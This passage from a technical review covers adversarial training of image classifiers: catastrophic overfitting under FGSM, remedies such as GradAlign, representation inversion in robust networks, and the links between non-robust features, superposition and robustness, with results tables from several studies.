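To follow the curvature during training, Andriushchenko and Flammarion used gradient alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\big]$$

Here η is random noise within the ℓ∞ budget, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two input gradients. The value is 1 if the gradient points in the same direction throughout the allowed region, and about 0 if faint noise turns it in an unrelated direction.

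In a ResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, three measures changed abruptly around epoch 23.

| Measure on test images | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so a single step raised the loss almost as much as many steps did. High alignment at the start of training makes this possible. The randomly initialised ResNet-18 had an alignment of 0.85, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove a lower limit of 0.5 for very wide one-layer networks with random weights.

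They also turned the measure into a penalty, GradAlign, which adds λ(1 − cos) to the FGSM training loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength. The next table shows robust accuracy without early stopping, averaged over five runs and tested at the same perturbation budget used in training.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
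| FGSM, random start | 45.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% | 42.08% | 24.04% |
| 2-step PGD | 48.43% | 9.92% | 47.28% | 14.30% |
| 10-step PGD | 50.04% | 33.24% | 52.08% | 38.32% |

A random start only delays collapse until the perturbation budget is larger. On CIFAR-10, it raised the largest safe budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but on SVHN it already failed at 8/255. Two-step PGD isn't safe either. Its average of 9.92% has a standard deviation of 14 points, which suggests that some runs collapsed and others didn't.

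GradAlign prevented the collapse in all these settings but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. A gap to ten-step PGD remains at large budgets, so keeping the loss nearly linear doesn't make one step fully equivalent to ten.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also combined FGSM with the penalty on gradient size that Ross and Doshi-Velez had used to get clearer maps. This prevented collapse at 8/255, but results were unstable at 16/255, where robust accuracy averaged 13.64% with a standard deviation of 11.2 points. GradAlign, which controls only the gradient's direction, should make gradient maps more stable under noise but not necessarily readable.

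On ImageNet, plain FGSM training remained robust at 2, 4 and 6/255, while the version with a random start collapsed at 6/255, the reverse of what happened on the smaller images of CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion didn't repeat these compute-heavy runs with other seeds, so the difference could be due to chance.

### One filter that caused the curvature

The best evidence about an individual learned feature comes from a much smaller network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with one convolutional layer of four 3×3 filters on CIFAR-10, using FGSM at 10/255. It collapsed around epoch 6. By then, one filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, a standard edge detector, in its red and green channels.

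A typical Laplace filter multiplies the central pixel by 4 and subtracts the four pixels next to it. If all five have a brightness of 0.5, the result is 4 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.5 = 0. The result is also zero where the brightness increases at a steady rate. The filter therefore removes smooth areas and keeps edges and isolated specks.

This makes the filter very sensitive to noise. Raising the central pixel by 10/255 and lowering its four neighbours by 10/255 changes the output by 80/255, or about 0.31. In a smooth part of a photograph, where the output would otherwise be near zero, nearly all of it comes from the noise.

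On clean images, the filter's output was mostly negative, so most of the ReLU gates that follow it were closed. Random noise within the budget opened nearly half of them. For a network with a single filter whose outputs all have equally large weights in the next layer, the gradient alignment is

$$\frac{n_{\text{both}}}{\sqrt{n_{\text{clean}}\;n_{\text{noisy}}}}$$

where n_clean and n_noisy are the numbers of open gates before and after adding the noise, and n_both is the number open both times. If 2 gates are open on the clean image and 50 on the noisy one, including the same 2, the alignment is 2/√100 = 0.2. FGSM calculates its step from the 2 open gates and ignores the effect of the 48 that may open on the way.

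After the collapse, one of the four filters and its outgoing weights grew much larger, while the other three did not. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set that filter's weights to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, the level before the collapse. This intervention is stronger evidence than a picture of the filter because it shows that this one feature produced most of the curvature. It doesn't show that removing the filter would also restore robustness to PGD.

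An edge detector is one of the easiest features for a person to understand, yet here it made the network's gradients almost useless. A network can therefore have readable filters without having readable gradient maps. The result may not extend to larger networks, where Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't find particular filters responsible for the collapse.

### Causing a collapse by adding a feature

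Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues approached the cause from the other direction, by changing the data. They added a faint pattern to each CIFAR-10 image that depended only on its class:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\,v(y)$$

Each pattern v(y) consists of broad areas with the value +1 or −1, and β sets its strength. The pattern predicts the label perfectly and is easy to learn. Whether it survives an attack depends on β and the training budget ε.

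If β was much smaller than ε, the networks did not use the pattern, and FGSM training gave about the same robustness as on the original data. If β was much larger, the pattern alone was enough for robust classification. But when β was close to ε, FGSM training collapsed, even at budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, where it doesn't collapse on the original images.

Most of the analysis uses β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, so an attack can reduce the pattern's strength from 8/255 to 2/255. Broad areas of light and dark in the photographs can easily hide what remains, so a robust network has to use the content of the photograph too.

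Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested which information the networks used by showing them images with the right pattern, with no pattern and with another class's pattern. The ordinary network was almost perfect with the right pattern, no better than chance without a pattern and almost always wrong with another class's pattern, so it used only the pattern. The PGD-trained network used both the pattern and the photograph. The FGSM-trained network also used both until it collapsed around epoch 8, after which it relied on the pattern alone.

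The internal features changed too. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise the original photographs from the activations in each network's last hidden layer. The classifiers' accuracy kept rising during PGD training. During FGSM training it rose at a similar rate at first, then declined after the collapse, so the layer was losing information it had learned about the photographs.

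Curvature rose at first under both kinds of training. It then levelled off with PGD but jumped with FGSM, ending about 100 times higher. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conjecture that the network needs a more curved loss surface to combine the pattern with the photograph, and that this curvature makes FGSM fail as a side effect. To test this, they removed everything in the photographs that overlapped with the patterns, which left nothing to combine. Curvature stayed low, and none of the tested values of β and ε caused a collapse.

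One explanation is that catastrophic overfitting is a learning shortcut, in which the classifier reaches high accuracy with easy features and avoids the harder, robust ones. Experiments establish this well for images with added patterns, and similar patterns also caused collapses on SVHN, Tiny ImageNet and other datasets, as well as under the ℓ2 norm. The evidence is less direct for unaltered photographs, where curvature rises in the same two stages but nobody has identified the corresponding easy feature.

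Fine detail in the images may contribute to the collapse. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10, robust accuracy after FGSM training at 8/255 rose from 0.0% to 47.0%. This is consistent with the noise-sensitive Laplace filter. But removing high frequencies didn't prevent collapse at 16/255, and the added patterns that cause collapse are mostly low-frequency, so fine detail can't be the only cause.

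### Gradient maps after a collapse

None of these experiments compares ordinary saliency maps or feature visualisations of the same network before and after a collapse. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues plotted the closest substitute, FGSM perturbations for the images with added patterns. These are in effect saliency maps without the relative sizes of the values.

Before the collapse, the perturbations partly followed the added patterns. Afterwards, the network depended almost entirely on those patterns, but the perturbations looked like noise and became increasingly high-frequency. The gradient no longer showed the one feature the network was known to use. The failure in BlockMNIST was different, because ordinary networks' gradients marked the useful digit but also an irrelevant patch.

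In the transfer tests on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, FGSM perturbations made with one collapsed network helped another classify the images. These tests used different data from the experiment in which the perturbations looked noisy, but together the results suggest that the perturbations can carry a signal about the class that people don't recognise.

The low gradient alignment also means that any map of a collapsed network may be correct for the exact image but shows very little about how the network responds to similar images. At an alignment of 0.05, adding invisible noise to a photograph would produce an almost unrelated map. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the gradients of their four-filter network changed dramatically when they added noise to the images.

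### Recent work on causes and remedies

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, the 2025 work with PGD results at two budgets, also reports that an early warning sign of collapse is the appearance of a few "abnormal" adversarial examples, for which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. FGSM also lowered the loss in the one-dimensional loss slice with a budget of 12. Penalizing the abnormal examples prevented collapse with little extra computation, which suggests that the distortion starts with a few images and then spreads.

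*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) studies features that help recognise several classes, as wheels might for cars and lorries. After a collapse, a score measuring how much the classes depend on the same features dropped sharply, and the network had lost most of the shared features it learned earlier. This agrees with the loss of information that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured. It also means less feature overlap between classes isn't necessarily a sign of better features.

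*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares collapse to a backdoor, a hidden response that someone plants in a network by adding a trigger pattern to its training images. In a collapsed network, the trigger would presumably be the FGSM perturbation. That would explain why accuracy can be higher with the perturbation than without it.

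*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to drift in the weights. These accounts may be compatible, since they concern the images, features and weights of the same network, but researchers haven't settled on one cause.

*SORA* (2026) groups remedies for this collapse by how they work. Some add random noise. N-FGSM, for example, uses larger noise and no clipping. Others adjust the step size during training, and a 2025 method does so for each image based on how similar the starting noise is to the gradient direction. A remedy that restores robust accuracy doesn't necessarily produce the same features as PGD training.

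### Checking whether a network has collapsed

Noisy maps like those Ross and Doshi-Velez saw after FGSM training could come from a collapse or from single-step training itself. Three checks help tell which.

The most direct way to detect a collapse is to measure accuracy under PGD after every epoch. Wong and colleagues found that a five-step attack on a single batch of training images was enough. Training images are suitable because robustness disappears on them too, whereas in robust overfitting, a slower problem, it declines only on test images.

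PGD can occasionally miss a collapse. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added their patterns to ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the loss surface of the collapsed networks became so curved that PGD also failed to find damaging perturbations. AutoAttack still found them, so it is worth running on the final network.

The second check compares accuracy under FGSM with accuracy on clean images. A working attack should make images harder to classify, so higher accuracy under FGSM is a strong warning of collapse. A sudden jump in FGSM accuracy is suspicious even if it stays below clean accuracy.

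Gradient alignment is a third check, and it needs only one extra gradient per image, computed at a noisy copy. A sharp fall in alignment within an epoch or so points to a collapse. This is more informative than any fixed threshold, because alignment also declined gradually during PGD training on CIFAR-10 and successful FGSM training on ImageNet. Saving the weights from just before and after a sharp fall would also allow a direct comparison of the saliency maps and feature visualisations.

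## Images recovered from internal features: one training step against seven

A saliency map shows how the pixels affect a network's output, but not what information its hidden layers hold about the image. Researchers study that by searching for images that produce chosen activations. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) used such searches to compare ordinary networks with PGD-trained ones. Goodwin and colleagues later ran similar searches on networks trained with a single attack step.

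### How the searches work

The searches use the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. Its activations for an image x form a list of numbers, R(x), called the image's representation. In a ResNet-50 the list has 2,048 entries, and each class score is a weighted sum of them plus a constant.

Representation inversion starts from a source image x₁ and changes it until its representation matches that of a target image x₂:

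$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\rVert_2$$

The search uses only the target's 2,048 activations, not its pixels. A 224×224 colour photograph has 150,528 pixel values, so a great many images must share almost the same activations, and the one the search finds may not look like the target.

Feature visualisation instead maximises the activation of a single unit i, from a starting image x₀:

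$$\max_{\delta}\; R(x_0+\delta)_i$$

Engstrom and colleagues solved both problems with gradient steps of length 1, taking 10,000 steps for an inversion and 200 for a single unit. They allowed δ a Euclidean length of up to 1,000, which was effectively no limit, since two images of this size can differ by at most √150,528, or about 388.

Earlier researchers usually added penalties or random transformations to make the results look more natural. Engstrom and colleagues left these out because using them makes it hard to tell whether a clear picture comes from the network or from the penalty.

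### Ordinary and PGD-trained networks

The robust networks were ResNet-50s trained with seven-step PGD, a random start and an ℓ2 budget of 3.0. On Restricted ImageNet, the robust network was 92.39% accurate on clean images and 81.91% under 20-step PGD at the same budget. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 98.01% and 4.74%. On full ImageNet, the robust network scored 57.90% and 35.16%, and the ordinary one scored 76.13% and 0.13%.

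Inversion gave very different results for the two kinds of network. With an ordinary network, the source image often looked almost unchanged after the search, although its representation had become nearly identical to the target's. Engstrom and colleagues could therefore easily make pairs of images that look completely different to a person but have almost the same representation in the network's last layer.

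With a PGD-trained network, the source image came to resemble the target, though not exactly. This happened with different source images and with pure noise as the starting point. It also happened when the targets were kaleidoscope patterns or images from ImageNet classes the network had never seen.

Engstrom and colleagues then limited how far the search could move from the source image. With the ordinary network, the search came close to the target's representation even under a small limit, but with the robust network it failed until the limit was far larger than the one used in adversarial training.

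Part of this follows from robustness itself. If moving an image by a distance of 1 never moves its representation by more than C, then matching a representation 20 away requires moving the image by at least 20/C. That minimum is 2 when C = 10, which is within the training budget of 3.0, and 100 when C = 0.2. This shows only that a match needs a large change, which could still look like noise. The pictures are separate evidence that the changes are recognisable.

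The single-unit pictures showed the same contrast. Those from ordinary networks looked meaningless or stayed close to the starting image, while those from robust networks showed recognisable patterns that were similar across starting images. For two randomly chosen units, Engstrom and colleagues also displayed the test photographs that activated the unit most, and these contained the same patterns. This is some evidence that such pictures reflect what units respond to in ordinary photographs, but two units are a small sample.

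They could also add a feature such as stripes to a photograph by raising one unit's activation until it exceeded every other unit's.

### What a failed or successful inversion proves

Robustness doesn't guarantee a recognisable inversion. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) inverted 100 images for each of several networks, starting from noise. They used LPIPS, an automatic measure of visual similarity, to count how often the result was closer to the target than to the starting noise.

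The search had three versions: a plain one, one with added terms that favour natural-looking images, and one with a term that pushes the result to look unlike the target. The table shows the success rates on CIFAR-10. The robust networks were trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0.

| Network | Robust accuracy | Plain search | Natural-looking | Unlike the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, robust | 50.92% | 63.25% | 79.00% | 0.33% |
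| DenseNet-121, robust | 52.86% | 82.75% | 86.25% | 1.33% |
| Inception-v3, robust | 51.02% | 23.25% | 64.75% | 3.00% |
| VGG16, robust | 48.36% | 0.25% | 41.41% | 1.00% |
| The same four, ordinary | 0% | 0% | 21–27% | 0–1.33% |

The robust VGG16 was almost as robust as the other three models, but nearly all its plain inversions failed. These scores are rough because they average four versions of LPIPS that often disagreed. People rated the VGG16 inversions more generously, but still well below the others, so the architecture clearly matters a lot.

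The last column is evidence against a stronger claim by Engstrom and colleagues, that images may need similar content to have similar representations in a robust network. Nanda and colleagues found images that matched the target's representation but not its appearance for every robust network they tried. Their search optimized directly against LPIPS, which probably exaggerates the failure, but the example images also looked nothing like their targets. Robust networks therefore have such images too, although the plain search tends not to find them.

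A failed inversion also doesn't prove that an ordinary network has discarded the visual detail. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a separate generator to reconstruct 64×64 ImageNet photographs from a classifier's class scores alone. The generator doesn't use the classifier's gradients, so noise in them can't degrade the reconstruction.

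Even for an ordinary ResNet-152, the rebuilt photographs generally kept the colours, textures and backgrounds of the originals. Those for a robust ResNet-152 were closer to the originals, with an average LPIPS distance of 0.314 against 0.376 for the ordinary model, and four viewers in a separate test also judged them closer. This suggests that adversarial training preserves more recoverable detail, but that much of the striking contrast between robust and ordinary models in gradient-based inversions comes from the gradients. The generator has also learned what photographs look like, so it can fill in plausible detail that the class scores don't contain.

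Whether a representation contains more detail also depends on the measure used. Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, found that adversarial training lowers the Fisher information that representations hold about the input. Fisher information measures, roughly, how strongly the representation responds to slight changes in the image. A robust representation should respond weakly to such changes, but it can still record the large differences between photographs.

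### One step against seven

Goodwin and colleagues trained ResNet-50s for 150 epochs on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, and on Restricted ImageNet with a budget of 3.0. Their one-step attack computes

$$\delta_1 = \delta_0 + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}$$

where δ₀ is a random point within the budget, g is the input gradient at x + δ₀, and α is 1.5ε. If δ₁ is longer than ε, the attack shortens it to ε. Their seven-step attack repeats the update with a smaller α of 2.5ε/7.

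The table gives training times in hours on two graphics processors. The best epoch is the one with the highest robust accuracy on the validation images.

| Training | CIFAR-10, all epochs | CIFAR-10, to best epoch | Restricted ImageNet, all epochs | Restricted ImageNet, to best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.2 | 0.9 | 17.7 | 12.3 |
| One step | 2.9 | 1.4 | 39.8 | 17.3 |
| Seven steps | 9.1 | 6.4 | 127.5 (estimate) | Not available |

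One-step training therefore took about a third as long as seven-step training. To compare robustness, Goodwin and colleagues attacked the networks with 20-step PGD and ten random restarts, at a range of ℓ2 budgets. The one-step networks were more accurate under small perturbations and the seven-step networks under large ones. Both were far more robust than the ordinary networks.

The crossing could occur even if the loss surface had no curvature, although curvature is the usual reason for taking more steps. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random starting point in the ℓ2 ball is almost always near the edge and almost at right angles to the gradient. After a step of 1.5ε along the gradient, δ has a length of about √(1 + 1.5²) = 1.8 times ε. Shortening δ to ε leaves a component along the gradient of only 1.5/1.8, or 83%, of ε. Seven steps of 2.5ε/7 raise this to about 98% when the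 loss is perfectly linear.

On CIFAR-10, one-step training was therefore a little like training with a smaller budget, which usually helps against small perturbations and hurts against large ones. Matching this share first would have made the test of the number of steps fairer.

### The pictures after one step

Goodwin and colleagues made three kinds of picture for Restricted ImageNet, including visualisations of single units. The ordinary network's unit visualisations looked like noise, while the one-step network's showed distinct patterns that generally made sense to a person. These patterns were slightly less complex than the seven-step network's.

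For the second kind, they used inversion with a mixed target, searching for an image whose representation matched a chosen point between those of two photographs. As the mixture changed, both robust networks gave smoother transitions between the photographs than the ordinary network did.

The third kind of image came from very large targeted attacks, which pushed an image of a turtle towards the class "crab" and an image of a fish towards "insect". With the ordinary network, the resulting images were hard to tell from the originals. With the one-step network, they resembled the target class, though perhaps a little less distinctly than with the seven-step network.

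These results are the most direct evidence that one attack step can produce readable features in a deep network. They fit Zhang and Zhu's finding that, at the smaller budget, FGSM training shifted networks away from texture almost as much as PGD training did. But Goodwin and colleagues judged the images only by eye, so "slightly less complex" is an impression. It is based on a handful of units, which they describe as randomly sampled and representative.

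The networks also differed in more than the number of steps. For Restricted ImageNet, the robustness test used a seven-step network that Engstrom and colleagues had already trained, and the pictures presumably come from it too. It was trained for 110 epochs instead of 150, with a different learning-rate schedule, stronger weight decay and attack steps of 0.5. Steps that short put only about 81% of the budget along the gradient if the random start is near the edge, so the explanation for CIFAR-10's crossing curves doesn't apply here. Any of these settings could have caused the small difference in the pictures.

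### Why this is not a test of FGSM

Goodwin and colleagues' single step follows the gradient itself, whereas FGSM follows only its sign. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, give the cosine of the angle between the two steps as

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\lVert g\rVert_1}{\lVert g\rVert_2\,\sqrt{d}}$$

where d is the number of pixel values and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. If all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image have gradients of equal size, the cosine is 1 and the steps are the same. If 30 values have large, equal gradients and the rest are tiny, it is about √(30/3,072), or 0.1, so the steps are almost at right angles.

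Mehouachi and Jabari suggest that catastrophic overfitting happens when such concentrated gradients occur under an ℓ∞ constraint. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, single-step training collapsed with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 but stayed stable with an ℓ2 budget of 32/255. The comparison favors the ℓ2 norm, since an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can be about 14 times as long as an ℓ2 perturbation of 32/255.

One-step ℓ2 training can collapse too. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added their class patterns to CIFAR-10, it collapsed at a budget of 1.5 when the patterns were strong enough, but not at 1.0, the budget Goodwin and colleagues used. If the budget is spread evenly, 1.0 on CIFAR-10 changes each pixel value by about 4.6/255, and 3.0 on Restricted ImageNet changes each by about 2/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that even plain FGSM training usually doesn't collapse at ℓ∞ budgets of that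 size. The recovered images therefore come from fairly mild conditions and don't show how a sign step or a larger budget would affect the features.

### Choosing the best epoch

Goodwin and colleagues measured robustness every five epochs and tested each network at its best epoch. Judging by the training times, the one-step CIFAR-10 network peaked around epoch 70 of 150, and the seven-step network around epoch 105. If the one-step network collapsed after epoch 70, the collapse wouldn't appear in the reported curves.

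An early peak alone is not a sign of collapse. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that the robust accuracy of PGD-trained networks typically peaks soon after the learning rate first drops, then slowly declines. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, it fell from 71.6% at its best to 68.9% at the end of training. Goodwin and colleagues lowered the learning rate at epochs 50 and 100, and both of their peaks came shortly after a drop.

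The selected one-step networks were also still robust to the 20-step attack, so a later collapse in robustness would not undermine the pictures made from them. It would, however, make one-step training riskier for anyone who trains to the end without checking robustness.

### Scores for recovered images

Boychev (2023), in *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training*, measured some of these images quantitatively, but compared only ordinary training with 20-step ℓ2 PGD training, so the study can't show whether one step is enough. Boychev trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.5, and ResNet-50 networks on 128×128 photographs from 150 ImageNet classes, with a budget of 1.5. All were trained from scratch under matching conditions.

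The inversion score is the distance between the original and recovered images in the features of a separate Inception network. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) evaluates images generated to maximise a class score by comparing the distributions of Inception features in generated and real images. Lower values are better for both measures.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Inversion distance | FID |
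|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 93.2% | 0.36% | 30.1 | 152.29 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 85% | 64.6% | 20.05 | 88.25 |
| 150 ImageNet classes, ordinary | 70.1% | 0.88% | 23.3 | 237.53 |
| 150 ImageNet classes, PGD | 55.8% | 35.4% | 12.84 | 81.2 |

PGD training improved both the inversion distances and the FID scores on both datasets. The FID results are the stronger evidence, because they use 9,000 or 10,000 generated images per network, while the inversion distances cover only the few examples shown. Real photographs had an FID of 5.39 on CIFAR-10 and 7.62 on the ImageNet classes, so even the robust networks' images were far from realistic.

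Boychev also made saliency maps with Integrated Gradients and with SHAP, a method based on game theory that divides a prediction among the pixels according to their average contribution. The robust networks' maps were smoother and concentrated on distinctive parts, such as a tiger's stripes. When the robust network misclassified a photograph of a padlock, its map highlighted the background, which Boychev thinks caused the mistake. He judged the maps by eye and didn't alter the highlighted pixels to see whether the prediction changed, so his explanation of the padlock error is plausible but untested.

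## Whether adversarial training separates features inside the network

Images recovered from PGD-trained networks often look like their targets, but we can't tell from them what the training changed. One explanation is that ordinary networks use patterns that predict the class but break under small perturbations, and that adversarial training stops them from using these patterns. Another is that ordinary networks pack too many features into each layer, so the features overlap, and that adversarial training reduces the overlap.

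### Predictive features that break under attack

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, use "feature" for any function that turns an image into a number. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they scale each feature f to have mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if the correlation stays positive under the worst allowed perturbation:

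$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful for classification, but not under adversarial perturbation. In the data model of Tsipras and colleagues, the average of the many weak features is useful but not robust, while the strong feature is useful and robust. Ordinary training rewards usefulness alone, while adversarial training penalises any classifier that relies on non-robust features.

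To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set with labels that look wrong. For each image, they chose a target class at random, used an ordinary network to find a small perturbation that made the network predict that class, and stored the perturbed image with the target class as its label. For example, an image of a dog perturbed towards "cat" still looks like a dog but is labelled "cat".

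In another version, a fixed rule chose the target class, so that, for example, the target for every dog image was "cat". The object a person sees in each image was then consistently paired with the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on these datasets in the ordinary way and tested them on unaltered images with correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
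| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the faint perturbations must contain patterns that also help to classify normal photographs. The fixed targets provide stronger evidence than the random ones because anything the network learns from the visible object lowers its accuracy. With random targets, a perturbation may also push robust features slightly towards the target class, and a follow-up analysis by Gabriel Goh found that this leakage can produce a small amount of test accuracy.

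Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. They used representation inversion on an adversarially trained network to rebuild each training image, starting from an unrelated photograph. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a network with good accuracy on both clean and attacked images. A network trained on images rebuilt from an ordinary network had almost no robustness. This supports the idea that robust networks discard non-robust features, since another network no longer learns those features from images rebuilt from their activations.

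The account doesn't cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite attacks that exploit no useful feature, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) treats such cases as "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the non-robust patterns are useful in general, because Ilyas and colleagues extracted them from networks trained on labelled images.

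### Three features in two dimensions

The other explanation, superposition, concerns how a layer stores its features. Suppose a layer with two units has to store three features, A, B and C. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120° apart:

$$v_A = (1,\,0),\qquad v_B = \big(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big),\qquad v_C = \big(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big)$$

The layer's activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. To read feature j back, the network projects the activation onto vⱼ. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the result as

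$$\text{reading}_j = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

where aⱼ is the true strength and the sum is interference from the other features. Here vⱼ·vᵢ is −0.5 for every pair.

| True strengths of A, B, C | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1, 0.2, 0 | 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

In the top row, a ReLU would set the two negative readings to zero, so the interference does no harm. In the middle row, raising B by 0.2 lowers the reading of A by 0.1, although A itself hasn't changed. The bottom row is an attack on A that changes every feature by 0.2. The reading of A falls by 0.4, twice as much as it would if the directions were at right angles. In a layer with thousands of features, an attack can add up many more small overlaps. Ordinary images activate few features at once, so they rarely cause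 this much interference.

The network could avoid the problem by storing only A and B, at right angles, but it would then lose C.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this mechanism in small networks with known overlaps. They used the overlaps to calculate the most damaging perturbation and compared it with the one that PGD found. The average cosine similarity between the two was between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with about 0 for random perturbations. They concluded that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that a network can also be vulnerable without it.

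### Changing superposition and changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, asked whether superposition and robustness each affect the other. Their toy models compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then try to reconstruct them. If a model stores a feature, the matching column of its weight matrix has a length of about 1. Gorton and Lewis therefore measure superposition by adding up the squared weights and dividing by the number of hidden units, which gives the number of features per dimension. A model that stores 40 features scores about 2, and any score above 1 means features must overlap.

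Gorton and Lewis increased superposition by making the features sparser, so that each was zero more often. Sparse features rarely interfere with one another, so a model gains more by storing extra ones. Across 30 models, vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from a dip where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. The correlation was about 0.99 for attacks calculated from the model's weights. Changing the sparsity also changes the input data, but they argue that this should, if anything, have hidden the trend.

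Gorton and Lewis trained the models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs to increase robustness. The attack added a little noise and took a single ℓ2 gradient step, with a budget of 10% of the input's length. Like the attack of Goodwin and colleagues, it followed the gradient rather than its sign, so it wasn't FGSM. At a given sparsity, the adversarially trained models had fewer features per dimension. In the pair of models whose overlaps Gorton and Lewis plotted, the average overlap in the ordinary model was about twice that in the robust one.

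Robust models were also often less vulnerable than their amount of superposition predicted, so the arrangement of overlaps between features may matter as well as the total overlap.

Nobody knows the true list of features in a real network, so for ResNet-18 Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as a proxy. They took ImageNet networks that other researchers had trained with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, and they don't state the number of attack steps used in training. They then trained sparse autoencoders on each network's activations. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, here eight times the number of dimensions in the layer, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. With 8, 16 or 32 directions per activation, the reconstruction error was lower for more robust networks.

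Gorton and Lewis take the lower error as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that a robust network's activations vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if the features overlapped as much as before. Gorton and Lewis also could not change superposition directly in ResNet-18, so they could test only how robustness affects the proxy.

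In the last stage of the network, a clean image activated 126 autoencoder features on average, an FGSM image 128 and a PGD image 351. If the extra features come from interference, FGSM images cause little of it in that stage, and training on them might do little to reduce it. This is a guess, because Gorton and Lewis didn't compare FGSM-trained and PGD-trained networks.

### Less overlap and readable units

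Gorton and Lewis assumed that less superposition makes units more readable but didn't test this. They say superposition could explain the unit visualisations of Engstrom and colleagues, reasoning that a unit can respond to a single concept when features don't overlap.

Separating features doesn't necessarily make individual units easier to interpret. Suppose a layer stores two features in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These are at right angles, so each feature can be read without interference from the other. But both activate the first unit equally strongly, so a person looking at that unit would see a mixture. To show that units became more readable, researchers would have to examine the units themselves, for example by asking people what each one responds to in ordinary photographs.

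Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, also leaves this question open but tries to connect superposition with non-robust features. He used the same kind of toy model, with 30 strong features (values multiplied by 6) and 70 weak ones (values multiplied by 0.2). Training with a one-step ℓ2 attack dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels he tested. Ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels. On this account, adversarial training removes the non-robust features, so the remaining ones need to overlap less.

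The design makes that outcome hard to avoid. The attack's budget was 10% of the average input length, or roughly 1 when each feature is active 10% of the time, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2. An attack could therefore completely overwhelm any weak feature. The models also reconstructed their inputs instead of classifying them, so "non-robust" here means only that a feature is weak, not that it predicts a class.

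### Cleaning each feature instead of removing it

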